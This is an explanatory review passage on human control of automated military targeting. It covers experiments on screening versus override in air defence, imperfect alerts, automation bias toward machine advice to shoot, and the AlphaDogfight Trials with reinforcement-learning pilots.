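An operator who looked only at position would be right 76% of the time. The designers had given the volunteers a single cue that was more accurate than all the computer's information combined, so human help was likely to make a difference. The experiment could still show whether people would discover the cue themselves and whether they could keep using it when the screen filled up.

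Most of the possible gain comes from the roughly 35% of aircraft on which the computer's cues split evenly. The computer can only guess at these, but position identifies 76% of them correctly. Using position for these aircraft adds 9 of the 12.4 percentage points between the computer's best accuracy and the best accuracy with all five cues. The other 3.4 points come from overruling a three-to-one majority of the computer's cues when position contradicts it. Under screening, an operator who used position to decide the unknowns and accepted every label the computer assigned would reach 73.8% accuracy while paying attention to about a third of the aircraft.

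### What happened when the screen filled up

Chinnis and colleagues concentrated on the even splits. They counted how often the decision followed position, which was the best available response even though position was sometimes wrong. An operator who always followed position would score 100%, and one who guessed would score 50%.

| Aircraft on screen | Manual | Screening | Override | Computer alone |
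|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 50% |
| 15 | 61.3% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 50% |

Every arrangement that included people scored higher than the computer alone, by far more than chance would explain, so people had clearly learned the extra cue. At low load, the three arrangements' scores were too close to rank. At high load, the manual score fell by 13 points, the override score by 7, and the screening score by only about 1.

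Screening probably held up at high load because it left the volunteer fewer aircraft to judge. Working manually at high load, he had to judge a new aircraft every 4 seconds. Under screening, only about one aircraft in three was marked as unknown, so he had one to judge every 11 or 12 seconds, almost exactly the pace of manual work at low load. Under override, he could not tell which labels were wrong without checking all of them.

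The evidence that screening works better than manual control at high load is fairly strong. Eighteen of the 24 volunteers did better with screening, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments if the two were equal. The evidence that screening works better than override is much weaker. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance is 7.4%, above the usual 5% limit, and the researchers had run about a dozen tests, which makes a chance result more likely. Thirteen people did better with screening, seven did better with override and four scored the same, and two of the thirteen account for more than half of the average difference.

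The override condition also had a flaw that a real system could avoid. When the cues split evenly, the computer displayed a randomly chosen label that looked just like one supported by all four cues. A volunteer could tell the difference only by reading the cues. An override display that showed the strength of the evidence might have done as well as screening, but Chinnis and colleagues did not test one.

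Screening's advantage over override is also smaller when measured by aircraft correctly identified than by the scores. Since position is right only 76% of the time, 6.4 more percentage points of good decisions produce about 3.3 more points of correct ones, and these decisions cover about a third of the aircraft. If the volunteers handled the rest equally well under both arrangements, screening led them to identify little more than one extra aircraft in 100 correctly.

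Differences between people were much larger. Across all six combinations, the weakest volunteer made the best response to 56% of the evenly split cases and the strongest to 91%. An army might gain as much by choosing or training its operators well as by changing the arrangement.

Chinnis and colleagues call the work a pilot experiment and its results tentative. The volunteers were not soldiers, and they were penalised no more for shooting down a friend than for missing an enemy. They also learned whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile soon after deciding. A real crew may not find out for hours what it has shot at, and without quick feedback it would have had little chance of discovering that position mattered. The researchers proposed that later experiments give less feedback, limit weapons and include an enemy that adapts.

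An engineer could make the more basic objection that once somebody knows position matters, it is easy to program into the computer, which would then reach 77% without help. Chinnis and colleagues reply in effect that designers can never guarantee they have included every relevant factor, so a system that excludes people may lose something useful. This is a good reason to keep an operator where conditions change, for example if the enemy learns to fly down the safe corridors, but a weaker one where the cues are stable and the crew has no information that the computer lacks.

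### Alerts that miss targets and alerts that raise false alarms

*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports a US Army experiment on what happens when a machine often fails to draw its operator's attention to the right things. Twenty-four students at the University of Central Florida played the gunner of a moving armoured vehicle. In each 15-minute run they had to fire at ten hostile targets and report ten civilians while operating a robot vehicle and answering questions over the radio.

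An icon on the screen and a belt of eight vibrating units showed the direction of possible hostile targets. Half the students used a system prone to false alarms, which signalled all ten hostile targets but also went off eight times when there was none. The other half used a system prone to misses, which signalled only two of the ten targets and gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence rate both systems as 60% reliable because each handled 12 of 20 events correctly. Neither system gave alerts for civilians.

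| Share of targets found | Watching the robot's video | Supervising a semi-autonomous robot | Driving the robot remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, alerts prone to false alarms | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Hostile, alerts prone to misses | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Civilians, alerts prone to false alarms | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| Civilians, alerts prone to misses | 58% | 47% | 41% |

A gunner who followed every alert from the system prone to false alarms would have found all ten hostile targets. The students found between five and eight, so they must have ignored some correct alerts or acted on them too late. The other system's alerts led to only two targets, but the students found five or six, so they kept searching for themselves. False alarms reduce what researchers call compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and misses reduce reliance, which is taking no precautions when no alert sounds.

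Student gunners who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did better with the alerts that missed targets, while those who rated themselves poor at it did better with the false alarms. Chen and Terrence suggest that the students with low self-ratings found it hard to do several jobs at once and relied on the alerts whatever their quality. The evidence is weak because it comes from splitting two groups of twelve by a questionnaire.

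Evidence from air traffic control is no clearer on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, report that reliable automation helped controllers detect conflicts between aircraft better and sooner than they did unaided. Imperfect automation made their performance significantly worse, but there was only marginal evidence that misses did more harm than false alarms. Designers therefore cannot assume that setting an alarm to go off too often is the safe choice.

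In an earlier experiment that Chen and Terrence describe, every alert was correct. The students' gunnery improved, but they noticed significantly fewer of the civilians, for whom there were no alerts. A machine that is very good at finding enemies may therefore make its operator less likely to see the people he should not shoot. Counting only the hostile targets found would not show this effect.

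### Organising information or recommending a shot

A computer can also help by organising information without recommending what to do. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared the two kinds of help in a "sensor-to-shooter" task, in which eighteen people chose targets and the friendly units to engage them. One aid organised the information they needed, and three others helped with the decision to differing degrees.

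People decided faster with correct aids than with no aid. With the more reliable aids, mistakes in the decision aids reduced accuracy more than mistakes in the information aid. With the less reliable aids, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy. A likely explanation is that people who have to make the comparison themselves are already partway to the right answer when the machine makes a mistake, while people given a usually good recommendation have less reason to make the comparison at all.

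*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found a broadly similar pattern. It ranked systems by degree of automation, using the stages and levels of Parasuraman and colleagues. The degree rises when the machine takes on a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, or does more of the work within a stage.

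With a higher degree of automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about what was going on and performed worse when the automation failed. The danger was greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In air defence, that is the step from displaying an aircraft's height, speed and IFF reply to telling the operator to fire.

When a computer does the identifying, operators can lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who has watched the computer identify aircraft may know only the labels it assigned, and not which aircraft were doubtful or why, as he would if he had identified them himself. If the computer stops working, he has to reassess those aircraft while more arrive.

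Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex work. In a reply to their fellow researcher Kaber, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and have emergent behaviour that cannot be predicted from experiments on simpler tasks. They would rather develop design principles from cases. A Patriot crew has radios, rules of engagement and a headquarters to consult, unlike a student choosing targets on a screen, so the size of the effects should not be carried over to real crews. It is more plausible that their direction carries over, since a crew also has to learn somehow what the computer was doing before it failed, but a realistic crew exercise would be much better evidence.

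Loss of skill is harder to study than loss of awareness. Chinnis and colleagues worried that automation would leave people unprepared for a breakdown, but their volunteers spent only six hours on the task in all. Chen and Terrence's experimental session lasted about an hour. Experiments this short can show that someone has lost track of the situation, but not whether a crew that has let the computer identify aircraft for a year could still do it by hand.

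### Leaving the pilot only the trigger

A person may still decide whether to release the weapon when a machine finds and identifies the target. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this arrangement with twelve pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots always held the flight path and corrected warning lights and gauges themselves. They attacked ground targets by hand, with a computer that found and identified the target but left them to fire, or with a computer that handled the whole attack.

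Both kinds of automation helped the pilots fly more accurately, and full automation helped more. In the monitoring task, pilots responded to a light or gauge faster when they controlled the firing (3.28 seconds on average) than when the computer fired for them (3.81 seconds). Hancock had expected full automation to feel more demanding, because pilots remained responsible for shots they did not control. The workload questionnaires showed no such difference, but the comparison is weak because the manual trials were shorter than the automated ones.

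Hancock takes the results as support for letting pilots keep the final decision to fire. The results show only that keeping it did little harm to performance in a simulator where one target appeared each minute. The computer chose the wrong weapon once in each automated trial, and pilots watching the fully automatic system missed the error only once. With so few errors and such good performance, the experiment could not show whether the pilot's decision prevented bad shots or which arrangement was safer. If targets had appeared more often, pilots might have had the same difficulty that the 1985 volunteers had at high load.

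### Changing the division as the work changes

All these arrangements stay fixed while the operator's situation changes. *What to Automate* (2013) blames many of automation's bad effects on designers settling in advance which functions the machine will perform and at what level. The alternative is to let the computer do more when the operator is busy and less when he is not. Chinnis and colleagues had already imagined such a system in 1985. The computer would collect and display data in quiet periods, recommend targets under heavier load, and perhaps take over the firing at the highest load.

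Either the operator or the computer then has to determine when to switch. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, distinguish adaptive systems, which change by themselves, from adaptable ones, which the operator changes. They generally prefer adaptive systems for dealing with fatigue, because a person may be a poor judge of his own state. An overloaded operator may also be too busy to notice the overload. But a computer that takes over firing because the operator's heart rate has risen may remove human control just when the situation is most confused. A system can avoid this by adapting only less consequential tasks, such as steering or searching.

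In experiments that Hinss and colleagues review, people who had worked for one to three hours became slower and less accurate when they switched tasks. The effect was smaller if they had a cue that the switch was coming or time to prepare for it. This suggests that a computer should warn operators before it returns a task, early enough for them to look at the screen first. Extreme fatigue also changed the kind of mistake people made. Train drivers on simulated eight-hour shifts at first did too much, such as braking unnecessarily, but when very tired they failed to act at all. If an air-defence operator can only veto shots, failing to act would let every shot go ahead.

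Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tested a compromise in which the computer proposes switching control and the pilot accepts or refuses. Participants flew a simulated Rafale, a French fighter, and had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and forbidden airspace. In one condition they had no help, in another they could switch on a simple autopilot for height and heading, and in the third an AI system recommended when it should take over the steering.

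| | No help | Pilot switches on autopilot | AI recommends takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues don't report the number of participants or any test of whether chance could explain the differences. Nearly all the averages are exact multiples of one eighth, which is consistent with as few as four people flying each condition twice. The mission stayed essentially the same, and the researchers list the AI condition last in each round of three flights. If participants flew them in that order, practice would account for some of the improvement. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, which the simple autopilot could not, so the better results may come from a better autopilot, regardless of who decided when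 to use it. The AI took over steering but left the strikes to the pilot, so the experiment provides little evidence about handing over the decision to fire.

The evidence for screening comes mainly from the 1985 experiment, and Chen and Terrence's results suggest that screening would help less if the computer often marked the wrong cases. The evidence on override is broader. Operators with few aircraft to watch can correct a computer quite well, but they become less useful as their workload grows, and the meta-analysis suggests that they will cope less well with a failure if the computer has been choosing the actions.

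Taking back full manual control during a raid looks like the worst option. Manual control had the lowest human score at high load in the 1985 experiment, and those volunteers had been working manually from the start of the run. An operator who switches off a computer he no longer trusts takes on the same work without having followed the earlier tracks. Where the system allows it, he would do better to take back a few doubtful aircraft and leave the rest to the computer. If the fault affects every track, he can stop the weapon from firing and then identify aircraft by hand, but any attackers will keep approaching while he does so.

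## Experiments on whether people accept a machine's advice to shoot

Unlike the volunteers in the 1985 air-defence experiment, participants in several more recent experiments did not find out whether each decision was right. Researchers contradicted the participants' judgement of a target and recorded how often participants accepted wrong advice (automation bias) or rejected correct advice (algorithm aversion).

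### A robot that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 students a simulated drone mission. They first showed the students pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of twelve trials, a student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, the student answered again, and finally the student decided whether to fire a missile.

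The robot told the students that it could process such pictures but might be wrong. In fact it had no information about the pictures, and it contradicted half of the students' answers, whether or not those answers were right. A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 adults in the United States.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
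| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

In the second experiment, people were right less than half the time after the robot disagreed with them. Someone who is right 65% of the time and always gives way when the robot disagrees will be right in only 35% of those trials. Over all twelve trials, accuracy fell about half as much as it did in the trials with disagreement, by about 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, because people hardly ever changed an answer that the robot agreed with.

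People had some reason to defer to the robot. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and people should usually follow advice from someone they think is more accurate than they are. The robot was not in fact more accurate, but people had little chance of finding that out. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and the robot's disagreements with them were only weak evidence that it was inaccurate. A person who is right 72% of the time, working with a machine that is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, should expect about four disagreements in twelve trials, and would see six or more about one time in six.

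Students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started out more confident (66% on average) than those who gave way (49%). But when the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points, even though it agreed at random. An officer who asks an operator how sure he is may therefore get an answer inflated by the machine's agreement.

The robot's appearance made little difference. It influenced the students as much when projected on a screen as when it stood in the room. Online, people changed 67.9% of the answers that a talking humanoid contradicted, compared with 68.9% for a talking machine and 65.1% for a machine that showed its verdict as text. The humanoid also repeated its objections and thanked people for changing their minds, while the text display did neither, so social pressure can explain only a small part of the result. Appearance may matter more in other tasks.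 In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played an air-traffic game with computer teammates that all had the same error rates. The players accepted more advice from the human-like teammates and from those of lower military rank.

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser or an accurate robot, so their results can't show whether people defer more to random advice from a machine than from a stranger, or whether they would treat an accurate machine differently. They also did not intend the task to resemble military target identification. People were less willing to abandon a judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was hostile, which is mildly reassuring because it may be harder for a machine's bad advice to cause an attack than to prevent one.

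### The same aircraft task for the public and for cadets

In the drone task, people could check the robot's advice only against their memory. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task in which they could often check the advice for themselves. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Some of the harder rounds hid one feature completely, which could make the advice impossible to check.

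In most rounds, people received advice after giving their first answer, and could then keep that answer or change it. The advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. Regardless of the description, the advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more background were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Their measure of background combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and experience, such as programming or using a translation app. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the group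 with the most background consisted more of people who had used or read about AI than of experts.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their choice to test the general public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and that there was no reason to think such people would do it differently from anyone else. A later experiment suggests that they do. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Many of these cadets could later use software such as Maven, which helps American commanders identify targets. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

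This analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the aircraft against the guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. Taken at face value, whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

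### What the percentages count

These figures look far lower than the 58% and 67% in the drone task, but the researchers counted different things.

| Result | What counts | Which trials |
|---|---|---|
| Drone task: 58.3% and 67.3% | Any change of identification | Those in which the robot disagreed, rightly or wrongly |
| Aircraft task: cadets 3.9%, public 9.0% | Changing to the AI's wrong answer | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
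| Aircraft task, adjusted estimate: cadets 8.3%, public 18.2% | Changing to the AI's wrong answer | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Aircraft task: cadets 44.4%, public 45.1% | Not changing to the AI's right answer | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

In about half the trials behind the 3.9% and 9.0% rates, the advice was right, so the error could not occur. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, both rates roughly doubled.

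Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals seem to include all rounds with AI advice. The 702 participants each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have included it. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, which would leave 780 rounds, but the researchers counted 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives about 524 rounds with AI advice before any are excluded, and the researchers counted 516.

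If the totals do include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person, someone whose first answers are right 70% of the time and who gives way whenever the AI contradicts him would score 100% on the drone-task measure but only 35% for automation bias on the aircraft task's simple count, because half the advice is wrong and only 70% of the wrong advice contradicts him. He would also score 35% for algorithm aversion without ever having rejected any advice, because the count would include trials in which his first answer was right and the AI agreed, so he had nothing to change. Someone who never changed an answer would score 50% for algorithm aversion. The reported 45% would therefore be a poor measure of how often people reject good advice.

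The cadets' advantage on wrong advice holds despite this problem. Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets, who did better in practice, probably gave more right first answers. Counting only cases where the advice contradicted the first answer would raise both groups' rates of being misled, but probably the public's by a larger factor.

None of these percentages can be used directly in the formula for overrides, because they do not show how often the person and the machine make the same mistake. The aircraft experiment also did not test the other half of automation bias, which is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. People could correct an answer only after advice had appeared.

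People gave way less often in the aircraft task, even after allowing for the counting, perhaps partly because they could check the advice. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, including the people, the time allowed and the presence of a robot. A better test would give the same people some rounds in which they could check the advice and some in which they couldn't. Like the students trying to remember a photograph, an air-defence operator who sees only the computer's symbol has little way to check the advice.

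### Training, timing or confidence?

West Point cadets receive military training and some teaching about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helped them. That is a reasonable guess, but students were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets had also been admitted to a selective academy, and 59% of them studied science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. All were at an American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Less than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

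In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. Some members of the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

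Another difficulty is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people direct experience of fluent but false answers. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people are still beginners with AI, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from the extra three years. American students of the cadets' age, tested in the same month, would be a much better comparison group.

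Greater knowledge of AI does not clearly explain the result either. In the adjusted analysis, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. But that analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study. The cadets' mixed attitudes may have helped. They were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people.

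It is also unclear whether people who kept their answers distrusted the machine or were just confident in what they had seen. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the two. If the cause were distrust of machines, people should take a human analyst's advice more readily, but the cadets were about equally likely to change their answers for either. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, similarly found that people in a simulated X-ray screening task made too little use of both an automated aid and what they thought was another person.

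Rejecting advice that turns out to be right is not always a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn define algorithm aversion as discarding an algorithm's advice despite evidence in favour of relying on it. In their task the advice was right only half the time, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done best to ignore it. The term fits more easily where a machine has a good record and the crew knows it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew, by their account, rejected correct information from the ship's combat system before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

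### Telling people how reliable the machine is

The obvious remedy is to tell people how often the machine is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, using a simulated aid for soldiers on foot. The aid labelled a target a friend if the target answered an IFF query and "unknown" if it did not. Twenty-four people used the aid at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told half of them the level.

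The share of "unknown" targets that are hostile should affect how much further evidence a soldier needs before he shoots. Suppose a wrong shot and a missed enemy are equally bad. If 60% of "unknown" targets are hostile, he should shoot when what he sees is at least two thirds as likely to come from an enemy as from someone else. If 80% are hostile, he should shoot when it is at least a quarter as likely. People who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who did not. However, people's trust in the aid's answers predicted how much they relied on it, while their beliefs about its reliability alone did not.

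A stated reliability can also be wrong or out of date. The share of "unknown" targets that are hostile changes when a unit enters a town full of civilians or when friendly transponders fail. Vaguer claims, such as that a system has been extensively tested, carry more risk. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described that way as for one described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the same habit would mislead a crew if the claim were false. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found that people looking for targets were more willing to follow an aid presented as expert and highly confident.

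An aid can instead signal its uncertainty case by case. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested this with 93 students using a submarine periscope simulator. Each student identified the type and heading of 96 ships with advice from a system that was right half the time overall, with its advice always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The researchers told all the students that the system worked well in clear conditions but poorly in haze and fog.

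The system spoke to some students in a monotone. With others its voice rose and fell at random, and with a third group it rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of the answer was wrong. The researchers measured students' sensitivity, meaning how well they told right advice from wrong. Sensitivity was 2.1 with the monotone, 2.2 with the random voice and 4.5 with the voice that rose on errors. A student with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 15% of wrong advice at a sensitivity of 2.1 and about 1% at 4.5. Giving the system a humanlike face had no effect.

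The test conditions were favorable, because the voice rose on every wrong answer and never on a correct one. A student could have done very well without looking at the ships. Real software can sound confident when it is wrong, and a crew that has learned to listen for doubt may stop checking when it hears none. The experiment still shows that people will use a good warning about individual cases, as screening requires.

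### Explanations, training and deciding first

Designers can also show the operator more of how a machine reached its answer. In an experiment on choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles, for example, the display might show only the plan, add the reasons for it, or also show the expected outcome and the uncertainty. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on such displays, about half of them military. Three found that people judged a machine's proposals more accurately when the display showed more, and two of the 17 found a heavier workload.

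Some displays improved people's understanding of the situation and others did not, and in one experiment people took longer to respond to the proposed plans. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the job. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust, whether they are simplistic or mentally demanding, according to a review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The most effective designs got people to question the machine's answer and verify it independently. A camera image beside a radar track would probably help more than a paragraph explaining why the computer classified the track as hostile.

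The effect of training is harder to assess because the West Point comparison does not isolate it. A proper trial would give some crews practice with a machine's typical errors, give the others the same hours of ordinary practice, and test both groups on errors they had not seen. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre that the Pentagon set up in 2023 to develop methods for assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people work with them.

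Another proposal is to make operators decide before they see the machine's advice, so that they have at least looked at the target for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a compulsory period of thought before the advice appears, or advice that appears only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced excessive trust in a machine's advice about healthy meals. But planning a meal is very different from choosing a target, and the drone task shows that deciding first is not enough. Every participant had already committed to an answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. People who saw the advice first might have done even worse, but neither the drone experiment nor the aircraft experiments included such a group.

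Recording the operator's first answer would also let instructors compare it with the machine's advice, the final decision and the correct answer, to find out how often a particular crew abandons right answers or refuses good advice. The procedure takes time, because the operator has to judge the target once alone and again after seeing the advice. Officers reviewing a list of fixed targets the day before a strike have time for this, but a ship's crew with seven seconds to stop a missile does not.

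## Human pilots against automated pilots in simulators and in flight

A dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other, leaves little time to consider a machine's advice, so engineers have tried to automate the flying itself. In the 1970s, NASA had a program that fought trained fighter pilots in a simulator. Hankins (1979), in *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, found that two versions of it "competed extremely well".

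### NASA's automated opponent

Pilots flew against the program in a simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center. Each sat in a cockpit inside a 40-foot sphere, where projectors showed the sky, the ground and the other aircraft. The simulator had two spheres, so two pilots could fight each other. But NASA also wanted an opponent that flew the same way every time, so that differences between pilots would not distort its comparisons of aircraft.

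Burgin, Fogel and Phelps (1975), in *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program*, explain how it chose its manoeuvres. At each decision point the program went through four steps:

1. It fitted a curve through the opponent's recent positions and extended the curve to predict where he would be a little later.
2. It calculated where its own aircraft would be after each of several short trial manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre combined a bank angle, a thrust setting and a load factor, which is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight.
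3. It answered a set of yes-or-no questions about each predicted situation and added up the points for every "yes".
4. It flew the manoeuvre with the highest total until the next decision.

A typical set had 15 yes-or-no questions. The first four were whether the opponent was in front, whether the program's aircraft was behind him, whether it could see him, and whether he was unable to see it. Others concerned weapon range, closing speed and energy, which combines speed and height, but none concerned whether the other aircraft was hostile. Every "yes" usually counted for one point, because nobody had worked out better weights. The program chose the maneuver with the most points, so if a hard left turn would earn 11 and a climb 9, it turned left.

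The engineers had first considered programming the manoeuvres that pilots learn from textbooks. They dropped the idea partly because the instructions, with phrases such as "when it becomes apparent", were too vague for a computer. Fighter pilots also said they rarely complete a textbook manoeuvre, because the opponent reacts. The program sometimes chose a manoeuvre and reversed it soon after, which looked like a weakness but often confused the human pilot.

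By 1975 the program was winning most of its fights against experienced pilots. Burgin and his colleagues limited how hard it could turn, and even simulated blackout, but it had an advantage because they did not model how difficult the aircraft was to handle. Hankins's comparison suggests that this advantage was not decisive. Both of his versions did well, though one flew a very complete model of the aircraft and the other a much simpler one based on lift, drag and thrust.

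The program also had better information than a pilot. When two copies of the program fought each other, the user could add errors of up to about 20% to their estimates of range and other quantities, to imitate human judgement. The designers had recognised this problem in the 1970s, and critics raised it again in 2020.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether artificial intelligence could learn to dogfight. Eight teams took part, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and ran the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest.

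Dan Javorsek, the DARPA manager in charge, says in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that many of the first programs flew into the ground or stopped pursuing the enemy and flew away. By the second trial, two months later, the programs were making recognisable dogfighting manoeuvres. The final took place over three days in August 2020, and the audience watched online.

Both sides flew a simulated F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source flight model that calculates the aircraft's movement along three axes and its rotation about them. The programs moved the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. Programs in many earlier studies had the easier task of choosing from preset turns and climbs.

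Nobody fired simulated bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the scoring rule. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2° wide extending from the attacker's nose. The damage per second was

D = (3000 − d)/2500

where d is the distance in feet. If full health counts as 1, an attacker destroys its opponent in one second at 500 feet, two seconds at 1,750 feet and ten seconds at 2,750 feet. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after five minutes was a draw.

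Under this rule, head-on attacks were very effective for anyone who could aim well enough. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 450 knots each. They close at about 1,520 feet per second and cross the scoring zone in 1.6 seconds. An aircraft that kept its nose pointed exactly at the other throughout would do 82% of the damage needed to destroy it. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second or less, a single perfect pass would destroy the opponent. Both aircraft can score this way, so the one that holds its aim within one degree for longer wins.

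Heron Systems, a small company, won the tournament by defeating Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its program then fought five times against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who used the call sign Banger and flew with a virtual-reality headset. The fights began from neutral positions at different heights, and the program won all five. It usually won with accurate attacks from the front as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight.

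### How a program learns to dogfight

The engineers of NASA's program wrote its questions themselves. The leading teams in 2020 used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Lockheed Martin's runner-up is a good example. Pope and colleagues trained it to find a policy π, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, that maximises

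Σ E[rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ))]

where rₜ is the reward at time t, sₜ is the situation, and H is the entropy of the choice of action, the same measure of uncertainty that Douer and Meyer use for human responsibility. The entropy term rewards the program for varying its actions, so that it does not settle too early on a mediocre tactic. The number α sets how much this variety is worth.

The simulation rewarded only damage. An untrained program that never pointed its aircraft at the opponent would get no reward to learn from, so the engineers added smaller rewards, with advice from fighter pilots. The program gained points for closing in from behind and lost them for flying too low or letting the opponent aim at it.

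The team trained three policies with different rewards. One was trained to reach the "control zone", the area behind an opponent where a pursuer cannot be shaken off. The other two were trained to shoot, one more aggressively than the other. Their rewards included no bonus for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. A fourth policy chose among the three ten times a second.

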